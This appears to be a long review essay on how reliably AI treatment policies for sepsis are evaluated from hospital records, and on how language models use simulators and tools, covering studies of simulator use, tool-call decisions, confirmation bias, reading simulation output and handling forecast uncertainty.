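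Pei and colleagues found an exact way to calculate how likely a model is to choose each treatment when its internal probabilities are available. Their model has to answer in a fixed format, with one digit from 0 to 4 for vasopressor and another for fluid. They multiply the model's probability for each vasopressor digit by its probability for each fluid digit given that vasopressor digit, which gives a probability for each of the 25 treatments. This method would be much harder to apply to a model that reasons at length or consults a simulator first, because the final digits depend on what the model has just written and read. Its true probability of choosing a dose is an average over all the reasoning and forecasts that could precede its answer.

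The doctors' probabilities are uncertain too, because nobody recorded them. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) estimated them with four statistical models and applied WIS to two sepsis policies. Both policies appeared better than the doctors, and the policy of never giving any drugs scored higher than the other.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

That odd result had already come up in an argument about the AI Clinician, a program trained on past hospital records using reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards. In their 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the program's choices had a reliably higher value than the doctors', and that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

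Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had raised problems with both kinds of evidence some months earlier. The group scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, and under WPDIS it seemed to beat every other policy they tried. Only the stays of patients who received neither treatment match this policy, and most of those patients were never very ill.

They also plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, as they would be for a good policy, but the curve had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Because the sickest patients get the largest doses, most deaths occur where the gap is large, whatever the policy recommends.

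In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In their own version of the analysis, they found that a policy of giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors. They also objected to giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that WIS scores a zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but argued that this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also noted that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients, and that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended action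 more than 5% of the time.

The reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't succeeding by withholding drugs, but it is less convincing on the wider problem, because matching stays can be unrepresentative in other ways, such as being short. The 5% figure is also less reassuring over a whole stay, because if doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, three matches in a row would occur in only about one case in 8,000.

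Some researchers have since stopped using these scores for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves them out, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very well. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, criticised the wider field for using inconsistent measures and for not comparing its policies with naive ones. Wu and colleagues cite that paper, but their tables include no random or never-treat policy. Adding both would have taken little work, and if either had scored higher than the doctors, readers would have known to distrust the other scores.

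### Tests short of a clinical trial

Defenders of off-policy evaluation argue that treating patients under a new policy to measure its death rate would be unethical without prior evidence that the policy is safe. Gottesman and colleagues add that it would be wrong to ignore records that could improve care. These are good reasons to study the records first, but they don't make a weak estimate more reliable. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their own system needed prospective testing before it would be ready for clinical use.

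Researchers can check the estimators on artificial patients, for whom the right answer is known. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) did this with a sepsis simulator and 50 datasets of 1,000 stays each. Its method adds annotations about what would have happened under treatments the patient didn't receive. With ideal annotations, it ranked policies almost perfectly. Real doctors' guesses would be less accurate, and the simulator is far simpler than a real patient.

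Checking policies against defined hazards, as Festor and colleagues did, can rule out some dangerous ones without estimating survival. A hospital could also run a model silently on current patients and have specialists review the cases where its recommendations differ from the treating doctors' decisions.

Experts can also judge a policy's choices directly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first scored a sepsis system on 6,928 past patients. Its weighted importance sampling (WIS) score was 2.97 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61. They then gave 228 physicians six difficult cases for which five specialists had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians working without the system made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they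 had always followed it.

The system may still do well on ordinary patients, because these cases were deliberately hard and expert ratings are not patient outcomes. There was also some warning in the WIS results, where the system's advantage disappeared in two groups of complex patients when the researchers scored them separately. But the problem was not visible in the overall score, the kind Wu and colleagues report. Physicians who saw the system's recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, often by adjusting its poor advice. That was not clearly better than working alone but far better than following the system, so even a correct score for a policy may not predict what happens when doctors use it.

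Only a trial can measure a policy's effect on survival, and the ethical objection to a trial is weaker when the policy stays close to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such policies, partly because researchers can evaluate them more accurately from records. Doctors already run randomised trials of higher and lower blood-pressure targets, and a policy that chooses only among accepted treatments could be tested in a similar trial, with doctors free to overrule it.

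## Deciding when to simulate and what to test

The sepsis scores are hard to trust because nobody can observe what the models' doses would have done. Games and robot tasks avoid this problem because we can see whether a run reached its goal. In a study first released in January 2026, Qian and colleagues used such tasks to test how well language models use a simulator whose forecasts are exactly right.

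### Nine models and an exact simulator

Qian and colleagues tested nine models that read images as well as text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four of the tasks were interactive:

- *FrozenLake*: cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole.
- *Sokoban*: push boxes onto targets, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good.
- *Navigation*: find an object in a 3D indoor scene.
- *PrimitiveSkill*: move objects with a robot arm.

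Each episode lasted at most 15 turns. The other four tasks were sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as which way a chair has moved between two photographs. For these, the simulator was the video generator Wan2.1.

The table gives each model's average success on the interactive tasks when the simulator was hidden, optional or compulsory. The last two columns show how often each model used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

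| | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Use, interactive tasks | Use, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 99.6% | 37% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% | 36% |
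| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% | 1.2% |

With optional access, average success fell for six models, stayed level for one and rose by 0.01 to 0.02 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On the visual questions, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.01.

The published percentages imply 684 interactive episodes per model, which is enough to distinguish the larger changes from chance. With optional access to the simulator, Llama-4-Maverick solved about 79 episodes that it had failed without it, but failed about 134 that it had solved. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. GPT-5 gained 64 episodes and lost 58, so its small rise could easily be due to chance.

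Qian and colleagues label these two kinds of episode "WM Helps" and "WM Hurts", but many of the changes were not caused by simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator in 45 episodes, but its result changed in about 139. On one set of visual questions, GPT-5 never called the video generator, and its answers still went from wrong to right in 6.9% of cases and from right to wrong in 6.5%. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains many of these changes. The extra instructions about the simulator may also have distracted the models.

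The interactive simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so forecasting error cannot explain the drops in success. But the models didn't know that the copy was exact. Their instructions described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which gave them a reason to discount correct forecasts.

### Simulating too rarely or too often

Rarely using a simulator isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-5 solved 74% of the navigation tasks without one, so in most of those episodes it had nothing to gain from simulating. Low use is harder to justify in Sokoban, where no model solved more than 6% of the puzzles without the simulator and a single bad push can make a puzzle impossible. But GPT-4o used the simulator in only 5% of the puzzles, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B never used it. Using it more often would not have been enough, because Llama-4-Maverick simulated in every puzzle, nearly six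 times on average, and solved 3%.

The wording of the instructions doesn't seem to explain why the models rarely simulate. Qian and colleagues tried instructions that favoured simulation and contained no example of acting without it. On the robot tasks, GPT-4o's rate of simulator use went from 12.9% to 13.7%, and GPT-5's went from 7.4% to 7.2%.

Research on other tools offers a clearer way to judge such decisions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, who are a different group from the authors of the sepsis study, distinguish *need* from *utility*. A model needs a tool if its answer without the tool would be unacceptable. The utility of a call is

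Δ = (score with the tool) − (score without it)

and a call is worth making if the expected Δ exceeds its cost. A model can need help and still gain nothing from the tool, as Llama-4-Maverick did in Sokoban. Utility is also harder to predict, since it depends on how the tool will behave as well as on what the model knows.

Seven models received a web search tool and 500 requests to describe people, places and other things. Working alone, GPT-OSS-120B gave inadequate answers to 350 of the requests, and searching improved 44% of those answers. Searching also made 32% of its 150 good answers worse. A newer model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose when to search. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each request, in hindsight, would have scored 0.94 and used search on 39% of requests. GPT-5.5 searched on 32%, which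 is close to that rate, but it did not pick the requests where searching helped.

The hindsight score probably overstates what better decisions could achieve, because picking the better of two answers tends to raise accuracy even when the tool does nothing. On the visual questions where GPT-5 never called the generator, it got about 69% right in one condition and 70% in the other, but at least one of its two answers was right 76% of the time. Variation of that size could account for much of the gap for GPT-5.5.

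Whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely also depends on the task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calculator calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On factual questions, the same model skipped a search it needed in 17.9% of cases and made an unnecessary one in 13.2%. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool in about 20% of cases where every available tool was irrelevant.

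A general instruction to use tools less is therefore a poor remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such instructions also removed calls that hard tasks needed, and that each skipped call reduced accuracy more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Simulators differ from calculators and search engines, though, and habits a model learned with those common tools may not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

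The closest evidence on simulation comes from *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a world model that draws a scene from new viewpoints to help answer questions about photographs. Accuracy was 62.0% without the world model and 66.6% when the system used it on every question. With perfect hindsight about when to use it, accuracy would have been 75.3%. These figures imply that constant simulation corrected about 13% of the answers and spoiled about 9%. It also required nearly a hundred times as much text and image processing. The hindsight figure has the same upward bias as before, but the spoiled answers suggest that deciding to skip the simulator can help as much as deciding to use it.

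### Simulating instead of acting

Some models in Qian and colleagues' study ran many simulations but made little progress. In Sokoban, Llama-4-Scout used an average of 7.8 of its 15 turns on simulation and solved 3% of the puzzles. Qian and colleagues describe transcripts in which models kept revising their plans or repeated a simulation request without using the previous result.

All nine models had lower success when they were required to simulate than when simulation was optional. For GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 0.22 to 0.04. Qian and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to simulate amplifies its existing weaknesses.

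Part of the fall comes from the test's design. Simulated turns count toward the limit of 15, so a model that simulates before every real turn can take at most seven real turns. Without a simulator, episodes averaged 8.6 turns across the nine models, and many needed more than seven. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o-mini used 14 of its 14.7 turns in navigation on simulation, which left less than one real turn per episode. Its success there fell from 0.26 without a simulator to 0.05, as would happen with almost any model that took so few real turns.

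The limit can't explain all of the harm, since the instructions didn't require 14 simulations and clearly stated that a simulated move changes nothing in the real environment. But a separate allowance for simulation would show how much of the harm comes from bad decisions and how much from lost turns.

GPT-5's results in FrozenLake suggest that the lost turns matter. It solved 77% of the games without the simulator, 89% with optional access and 91% with compulsory access. Even with compulsory access, it finished these short games in under six turns on average, well inside the limit. A fall into a hole is also easy to recognise in a forecast. With only 64 games, the gain's size is uncertain, and GPT-5 did worse with compulsory access in navigation and the robot tasks.

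Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often. They interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion, which is plausible, but the pattern does not show that the extra calls caused the failures. Suppose a model makes one call on easy puzzles, which raises its success rate from 80% to 90%, and five calls on hard puzzles, which raise it from 10% to 20%. The success rate would then be 90% with one call and 20% with five, so simulation would look harmful even though it helped on both kinds of puzzle.

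Early success has a similar effect, because an episode ends when the model reaches the goal, while a failing episode often continues to the limit and leaves more time for simulator calls. An experimenter could measure the effect of the calls themselves by randomly varying how many calls a model may make on the same puzzle.

Frequent simulation can be useful when each run tests something new, such as whether a design change worked. Sending the same request to an exact simulator twice gives no new information. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on building models of engineering systems in Simulink, a program for designing and simulating them. When the agent could no longer run the models it built, its average score on ten tasks fell from 78.5 to 7.9. The researchers had picked tasks on which it did well with full tools, which exaggerates the fall, but its score dropped on all ten.

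### Testing only the favoured action

Even a well-timed simulation may be a poor test. Qian and colleagues found that models often formed a guess and then used the simulator to check only that guess. They suggest simulating several possibilities and choosing between them.

Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people since Peter Wason's experiment of 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12, and then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, since it also gets a yes but doesn't fit the suspected rule.

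In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles of this kind to eleven language models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, only about one test in eight contradicted the guess. Models that proposed more contradicting triples tended to find the rule more often, but other abilities matter too. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although the model proposed far fewer contradicting triples.

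Prompts that encouraged models to consider opposites or track two complementary rules raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. The two-rule prompt lowered average success from about 19% to 13% among the other five, so whether such prompting helps depends on the model.

Jhaveri and colleagues note that testing a favoured guess is not always a sign of bias, because the test may prove the guess wrong. The same goes for testing a favoured action, which may turn out to fail. Suppose action A has a 60% chance of reaching the goal and action B, independently, has a 50% chance. If an exact simulator shows whether an action reaches the goal, the model can test A and switch to B if A fails. It then succeeds 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and testing B as well before choosing would not raise that rate.

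Testing only the model's first choice does more harm when results are a matter of degree. In sepsis, a model might simulate one dose, get a forecast mean arterial pressure of 70 and a slightly lower lactate, and stop because that looks good enough. It would not have tested whether a smaller dose would do as well with less risk.

The video generator can also make a model's mistake look convincing, because the model's request describes what the video should show. For example, a model might wrongly infer that a chair moved left and request a video of that movement. The model might detect that the video doesn't match the second photograph, but a vague request or a poor video makes that less likely. An exact simulator doesn't have this weakness, because the rules of the game determine the result regardless of what the model predicts.

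Qian and colleagues' instructions may have encouraged the habit. They told models to use the FrozenLake simulator to "validate hypotheses", and their worked example for visual questions simulates only one direction for the chair. When access was compulsory, models had to preview their intended actions but did not have to try an alternative. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the instructions rather than the models, though the number puzzles suggest that models have some tendency of this kind.

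### How reliable the diagnosis is

To classify the failures at scale, Qian and colleagues first examined 60 cases by hand and defined eight categories for how the simulator helped and eight for how it harmed. GPT-4o then compared the transcripts with and without the simulator and chose a main cause for each case. It agreed with the human label in 82% of the original 60 cases.

They attribute 53% of 7,126 failures to confusion or misreading, which can occur even when the model requests the right simulation. Excessive planning accounts for 22%, poorly formed requests for 16%, and repeated actions without progress for 9%. Two smaller categories bring the total to 110%, so some cases probably count more than once. Most of the cases must come from the visual questions, because the interactive tasks produced only about 2,200 "WM Hurts" cases.

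These shares are rough at best. GPT-4o, the classifier, was also one of the nine models under test, and the reviewers checked it mainly on the cases that had supplied the categories. A larger problem is that many results changed without any simulator call. The method, as described, does not remove such cases, and a classifier required to assign a cause may attribute ordinary variation to the simulator. The transcripts are good evidence that each kind of failure happens, but weak evidence about which is most common.

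The study also doesn't show whether better videos would help with the visual questions. When Qian and colleagues replaced Wan2.1 with the stronger Wan2.2, accuracy changed by at most 0.01. But they tested this on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which had called the first generator on 0% and about 1% of the questions, so a better one could make little difference. In *FlowBench* (2026), a model got 50.7% right when it generated an image of the outcome before answering, and 55.7% when it answered directly. The researchers attribute the drop to poor image quality.

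Separating real from simulated results more clearly in the models' records might have prevented some errors. Qian and colleagues also left out Claude and Gemini models because of cost, and the strongest model they tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

### Making models compare different plans

Compulsory simulation had a much better result in a study of newer models, *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, November 2026). The study asked eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to manage a person's driving for a day in a simulated city, deciding when to leave, which route to take, and where to park and refuel. An unfinished day scores 0. A finished day scores 100 if it takes no more of the user's time and money than a strong plan made with full knowledge of the day's events, and the score halves for every 10% of extra time and money.

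Without a simulator, the models finished most days but wasted the user's time. Both Claude models usually had the user leave as early as possible, so the user waited about an hour at the door before fixed appointments. Hu and colleagues then required the models to simulate before acting and again whenever events departed from the plan. They told the models to submit two to four complete plans, at least two with clearly different starting times. The simulator ran each plan to the end of the day using forecast traffic, reported the delays and costs, and recommended the lowest-cost plan that finished the day. The model could accept or reject the recommendation.

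All eight models improved, and the average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38.3 to 62.5, and its average wait at the door fell from 26 minutes to under 5. This simulator was less accurate than Qian and colleagues' because it could not predict new crashes or changes in the user's plans. But simulating took no time in the city, each forecast covered the whole day, and the models had to compare meaningfully different alternatives.

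The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing different plans, because no condition limited the models to a single plan. The new procedure also stopped models from giving up while a workable plan existed, and it allowed twice as much text per turn. The recommendation used the same cost formula as the final score, though a version without that formula kept more than half of the gain for the three models tested with it.

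Hu and colleagues separated the effect of the simulator from that of the procedure around it for two models. GPT-6 Luna scored 27.5 originally, 34.0 when it wrote its own forecasts for several plans, and 41.2 when the simulator supplied the forecasts without a recommendation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 29.6, 24.1 and 32.2 in the same conditions. Both models scored 7 to 8 points higher with the simulator's forecasts than with their own, but DeepSeek gained only 2.6 points over its original score because it often ignored cheaper plans that it had simulated.

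Better candidates can also reduce the number of simulations a model needs. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis et al., 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to find good settings for the computers that run language models. The system searches a library of papers, code and past measurements for promising settings, then simulates only those. It came within 5% of the best result after a median of 6 to 7 simulator calls, compared with 15 for an agent with the same tools but no library. These counts exclude the earlier simulator runs whose results are in the library.

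## Reading what the simulator returns

A model can simulate the right actions and still misread the results. In a rough classification, Qian and colleagues attributed about half of the failures to confusion or misreading. An experiment with placebo forecasts shows that models do respond to forecasts, but a model can respond to a number without reading it correctly. The clearest evidence on how models read results comes from a geochemistry simulator, where researchers could trace the correct number from the simulation to the final answer and see where the model lost it.

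### The right number in two files

PHREEQC is a program that calculates the chemistry of water, such as its acidity after someone adds an acid. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues gave six language models access to PHREEQC and asked them 158 four-option questions about what it would calculate. The models wrote the input files, ran the simulations and chose an answer. On most numeric questions, the wrong options differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a good estimate isn't enough. Without the simulator, no model got more than 46% right.

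PHREEQC writes its results to a report, which can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the tool pasted the report into the model's input, cutting out the middle if the report was longer than 100,000 characters. In another, the model received a table of contents and had to select which sections to open. Many agent systems now similarly save long outputs to files to reduce the amount of text the model has to process.

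With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It changed by less than one point for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, often gave no usable answer, so Zhang and colleagues analysed it separately.)

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and colleagues could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulations and check whether the model had computed the correct value, whether that value appeared in anything the model read, and whether the model then answered with it. These are the results for the 137 numeric questions:

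| | Computed the value (%) | Saw it, if computed (%) | Answered correctly, if seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, report pasted in | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1, table of contents | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2, report pasted in | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2, table of contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4, report pasted in | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, table of contents | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |

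With the table of contents, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often as in the other condition, but they saw it less often, and when they saw it, they used it less often. GPT-5.4 had the same two losses, but it also computed the correct value more often, so its overall score did not show them.

The losses come mostly from models reading a second file instead of the report. A model can have PHREEQC write selected values to this file, which gives them with more digits than the report does. When the models had only a table of contents, they often read this short file and never opened the report. GPT-5.2 skipped the report in 60% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.4 in 42%, compared with about 10% for Sonnet.

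One question asks for the pH of pure water after sulfuric acid is added. The report gives 2.751, which is the correct option, and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, truncated the number to three decimal places and chose 2.750. In 35 runs, GPT-5.2 saw a number that rounds to the correct option but matches a wrong one when truncated, and it chose the wrong one in 26. Sonnet did so in 1 of 35. In other runs, the model's own file contained a different quantity, such as a logarithm, and the model answered from that.

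To confirm that the loss came from how the report was delivered, Zhang and colleagues stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation. They continued each run three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. The files were identical, but GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The 95% interval for the difference is 4.6 to 14.5 points. The loss was as large for reports short enough to paste in whole.

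A one-paragraph instruction naming the report as the authoritative source almost eliminated the problem. The models opened the report, and when they had the correct value, they used it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored about eight points higher than it had in either original condition. An instruction to round correctly had no such effect, and GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated number in 17 of 25 cases.

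Zhang and colleagues conclude that rounding error alone does not explain the loss. This is convincing for GPT-5.1, whose accuracy would still be 8.5 points lower with the table of contents even if every answer it cut short counted as correct. For GPT-5.2, the gap would shrink from 8.4 points to 2.8, so most of its loss comes from cutting numbers short.

This mistake matters only as much as the last digit does, and few decisions would change if the pH were 2.750 instead of 2.751. GPT-5.2 never computed the right value in more than a third of its runs, so reading was not the main source of error. A human user with eight years of experience had the same difficulty, answering 60 of 75 questions correctly and declining 13, mostly because the simulation result matched none of the options. The GPT models ran at default settings, and explicit reasoning might reduce the reading errors.

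### A forecast that needed a second look

Every value in a PHREEQC report was correct for these questions, provided the model had set up the simulation properly. With a sepsis forecast, the reader must also decide how much to trust each number. Wu and colleagues' example of the 76-year-old man shows how their trained agent, SepsisAgent, handled this.

The agent simulated three doses of fluid without a vasopressor, then ordered the highest. The last column gives the update it received after that order, which also came from the simulator:

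| | Now | Low | Medium | Very high | Update after very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Urine (mL in 4 hours) | 600 | 55.6 | 1,719.3 | 679.3 | 701.4 |
| Platelets (thousand/µL) | 151 | 58.8 | 220.3 | 180.5 | 130.8 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91.2 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
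| Heart rate (per minute) | 63.9 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 81.6 | 53.7 |

The agent noted that every dose kept MAP above 65. It chose very high fluid because that forecast had the best lactate and MAP, "with good urine output". It didn't mention that forecast platelets, the cells that help blood clot, ranged from 59 to 220 depending on the dose, or that its chosen dose had the lowest forecast oxygen saturation, nine points below the forecast for low fluid. The low oxygen should have counted against the dose unless the agent doubted the forecasts, in which case it had little reason to rely on the lactate figure.

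The agent had similar trouble with the updates. After the first one, it described "mild increases in liver enzymes", although one of the two enzymes had the impossible negative value mentioned earlier. At hour 48 it found no evidence of acute kidney injury, although creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen from 0.9 at hour 4 to 1.6. Under the usual clinical definition, a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours is enough for the diagnosis.

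This is a single example with some steps omitted, and the agent, unlike the untrained models, had been trained. It shows how such output can mislead a reader, but not how often that happens. The agent's written reasons may also not be its real ones. Its training rewarded good results in this same simulator, so it may have learned to favour large amounts of fluid regardless of the forecasts.

### How to check the forecasts

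A careful reader could have found problems in the forecasts before choosing a dose. The amount of fluid given is unlikely to move a platelet count from 151 to either 59 or 220 in four hours. Fluid dilutes the blood, so more fluid should lower the count slightly, but the lowest forecast goes with the smallest dose. The blood pressures forecast for medium fluid also conflict, as noted earlier, by about 20 mmHg, compared with only 5 mmHg for the patient's actual starting values.

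Of the 14 measurements in the forecasts, only four clearly rise or fall steadily as the fluid dose goes from low to medium to very high: MAP, heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pH. Three random numbers will be in rising or falling order one time in three, so noise alone would produce four or five steady trends among 14 measurements. Fluid may still have an effect in the simulator, but any effect is hard to see in single forecasts.

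The next check is to simulate the same dose again. If the numbers change, the spread between repeats shows how noisy the forecasts are. Wu and colleagues write in one place that their simulator draws a forecast at random and in another that it returns the mean, which would be the same every time. The update after the agent's order happens to repeat the simulation, and its values differ, which suggests random draws.

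With that repeat, we can roughly test whether the difference in lactate between low and very high fluid exceeds the noise:

1. The two draws for very high fluid, 1.3 and 1.8, differ by 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5/√2 = 0.35 for a single draw.
2. Their average is 1.55, which is 0.75 below the single draw of 2.3 for low fluid.
3. The standard error of that gap is 0.35 × √(1/2 + 1) = 0.43, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors.

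Because the estimate of the noise comes from only one pair of draws, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The same calculation for MAP gives about three in ten. Both calculations assume that the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every dose. So the two improvements the agent gave as its reasons could easily be noise.

More repeats would have made the comparison between doses more precise. With n forecasts for each of two doses, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one forecast. The update after the first order allows the agent three more rounds of simulation, with up to three treatments in each. The agent could use eight of those nine forecasts to test two doses four times each, which would reduce the standard error of the difference in lactate to about 0.25. The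 tool's description doesn't rule out listing the same dose more than once.

Repeating a simulation reveals only random error. If the network has learned the wrong effect of fluid from hospital records, every run will contain the same mistake. Choosing the option with the best of several noisy forecasts also makes that option look better than it is.

After these checks, a careful reader would know that the patient's MAP was already above target, his lactate was slightly high, and the simulator had not shown a reliable difference between the doses. A low dose would satisfy the guideline rules in the prompt, so giving a low or medium dose and measuring again four hours later would be easier to defend than giving the maximum.

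### Do models make these checks?

Models can miss implausible results from other tools too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a location record that put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within 10 minutes. None of the eleven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pointed out the problem. This is one case from a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often models miss such results.

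A model may also notice a problem with a result and still use it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but incorrect results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the incorrect results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. In some cases, a model adopted the incorrect result even after questioning it in its reasoning or writing down the correct answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes failing to identify a sign of unreliability from identifying it but leaving the answer unchanged. A clearer warning would address only the failure to identify the sign.

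The best evidence on repeated measurements comes from *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulated a laboratory search for the best of 160,000 protein-like candidates. Each model had 60 measurements, which it could use to test new candidates or repeat earlier tests. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats, and both found better candidates than any of the five models.

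Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. They still used at least half this way when the readings were exact and a repeat added no information, so noise was not the main reason for repeating. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% on repeats, and in 78% of its runs it based its final choice on a single reading.

How often to repeat a measurement depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between candidates. In the artificial set, the ten best candidates were all within about a third of a standard deviation of the best one, so measuring each once could easily put them in the wrong order. In data from GB1, a real protein, the ten best were spread over about three standard deviations, and the best scripted strategy almost never repeated a measurement.

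In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) tested whether agents compare an error with a stated noise level. The agents built simulations of devices such as a motor with a load, using measurements whose noise level was given in the instructions. An agent can check whether the fit is good enough by dividing the simulation's error by the noise. Models that had managed a good fit on at least one task had 58 failed runs. In 39 of these, the agent delivered a simulation that didn't fit even the data used to build it. Agents mentioned the mismatch in about half of the accompanying reports.

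The instructions had not defined how close was close enough. When Frochte and Schmidt added a threshold to three cases where these failures were common, the agents compared their results with it and more of them passed. Some improvement might have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked cases with poor results. But the change in behaviour suggests that the agents could make the comparison but often didn't realise they should.

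The standard way to combine two independent estimates of the same quantity, when their standard deviations σ are known, is to weight each by 1/σ². Suppose a doctor expects a lactate of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a simulator forecasts 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The doctor's estimate gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is about 2.0. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) found that more accurate models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to adjust to noise in roughly this way without being told to, though high accuracy did not guarantee good weighting. SepsisAgent could not have done this calculation because its forecasts came without standard deviations.

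### Showing uncertainty in the output

The sepsis simulator already calculates means and standard deviations, and it could show them to the agent. The agent would then compare means instead of random draws, and the standard deviations would show how widely the results could vary.

The standard deviation could still mislead a reader who is comparing doses. It describes how much results vary among similar patients on the same treatment, and a dose can improve the average even if individual results overlap heavily. It also doesn't show how well the network has learned the effect of fluid. The reader needs the difference between the two means and a margin of error for that difference. One way to estimate the margin is to train several networks on different samples of the records and see how much their estimates of the difference vary.

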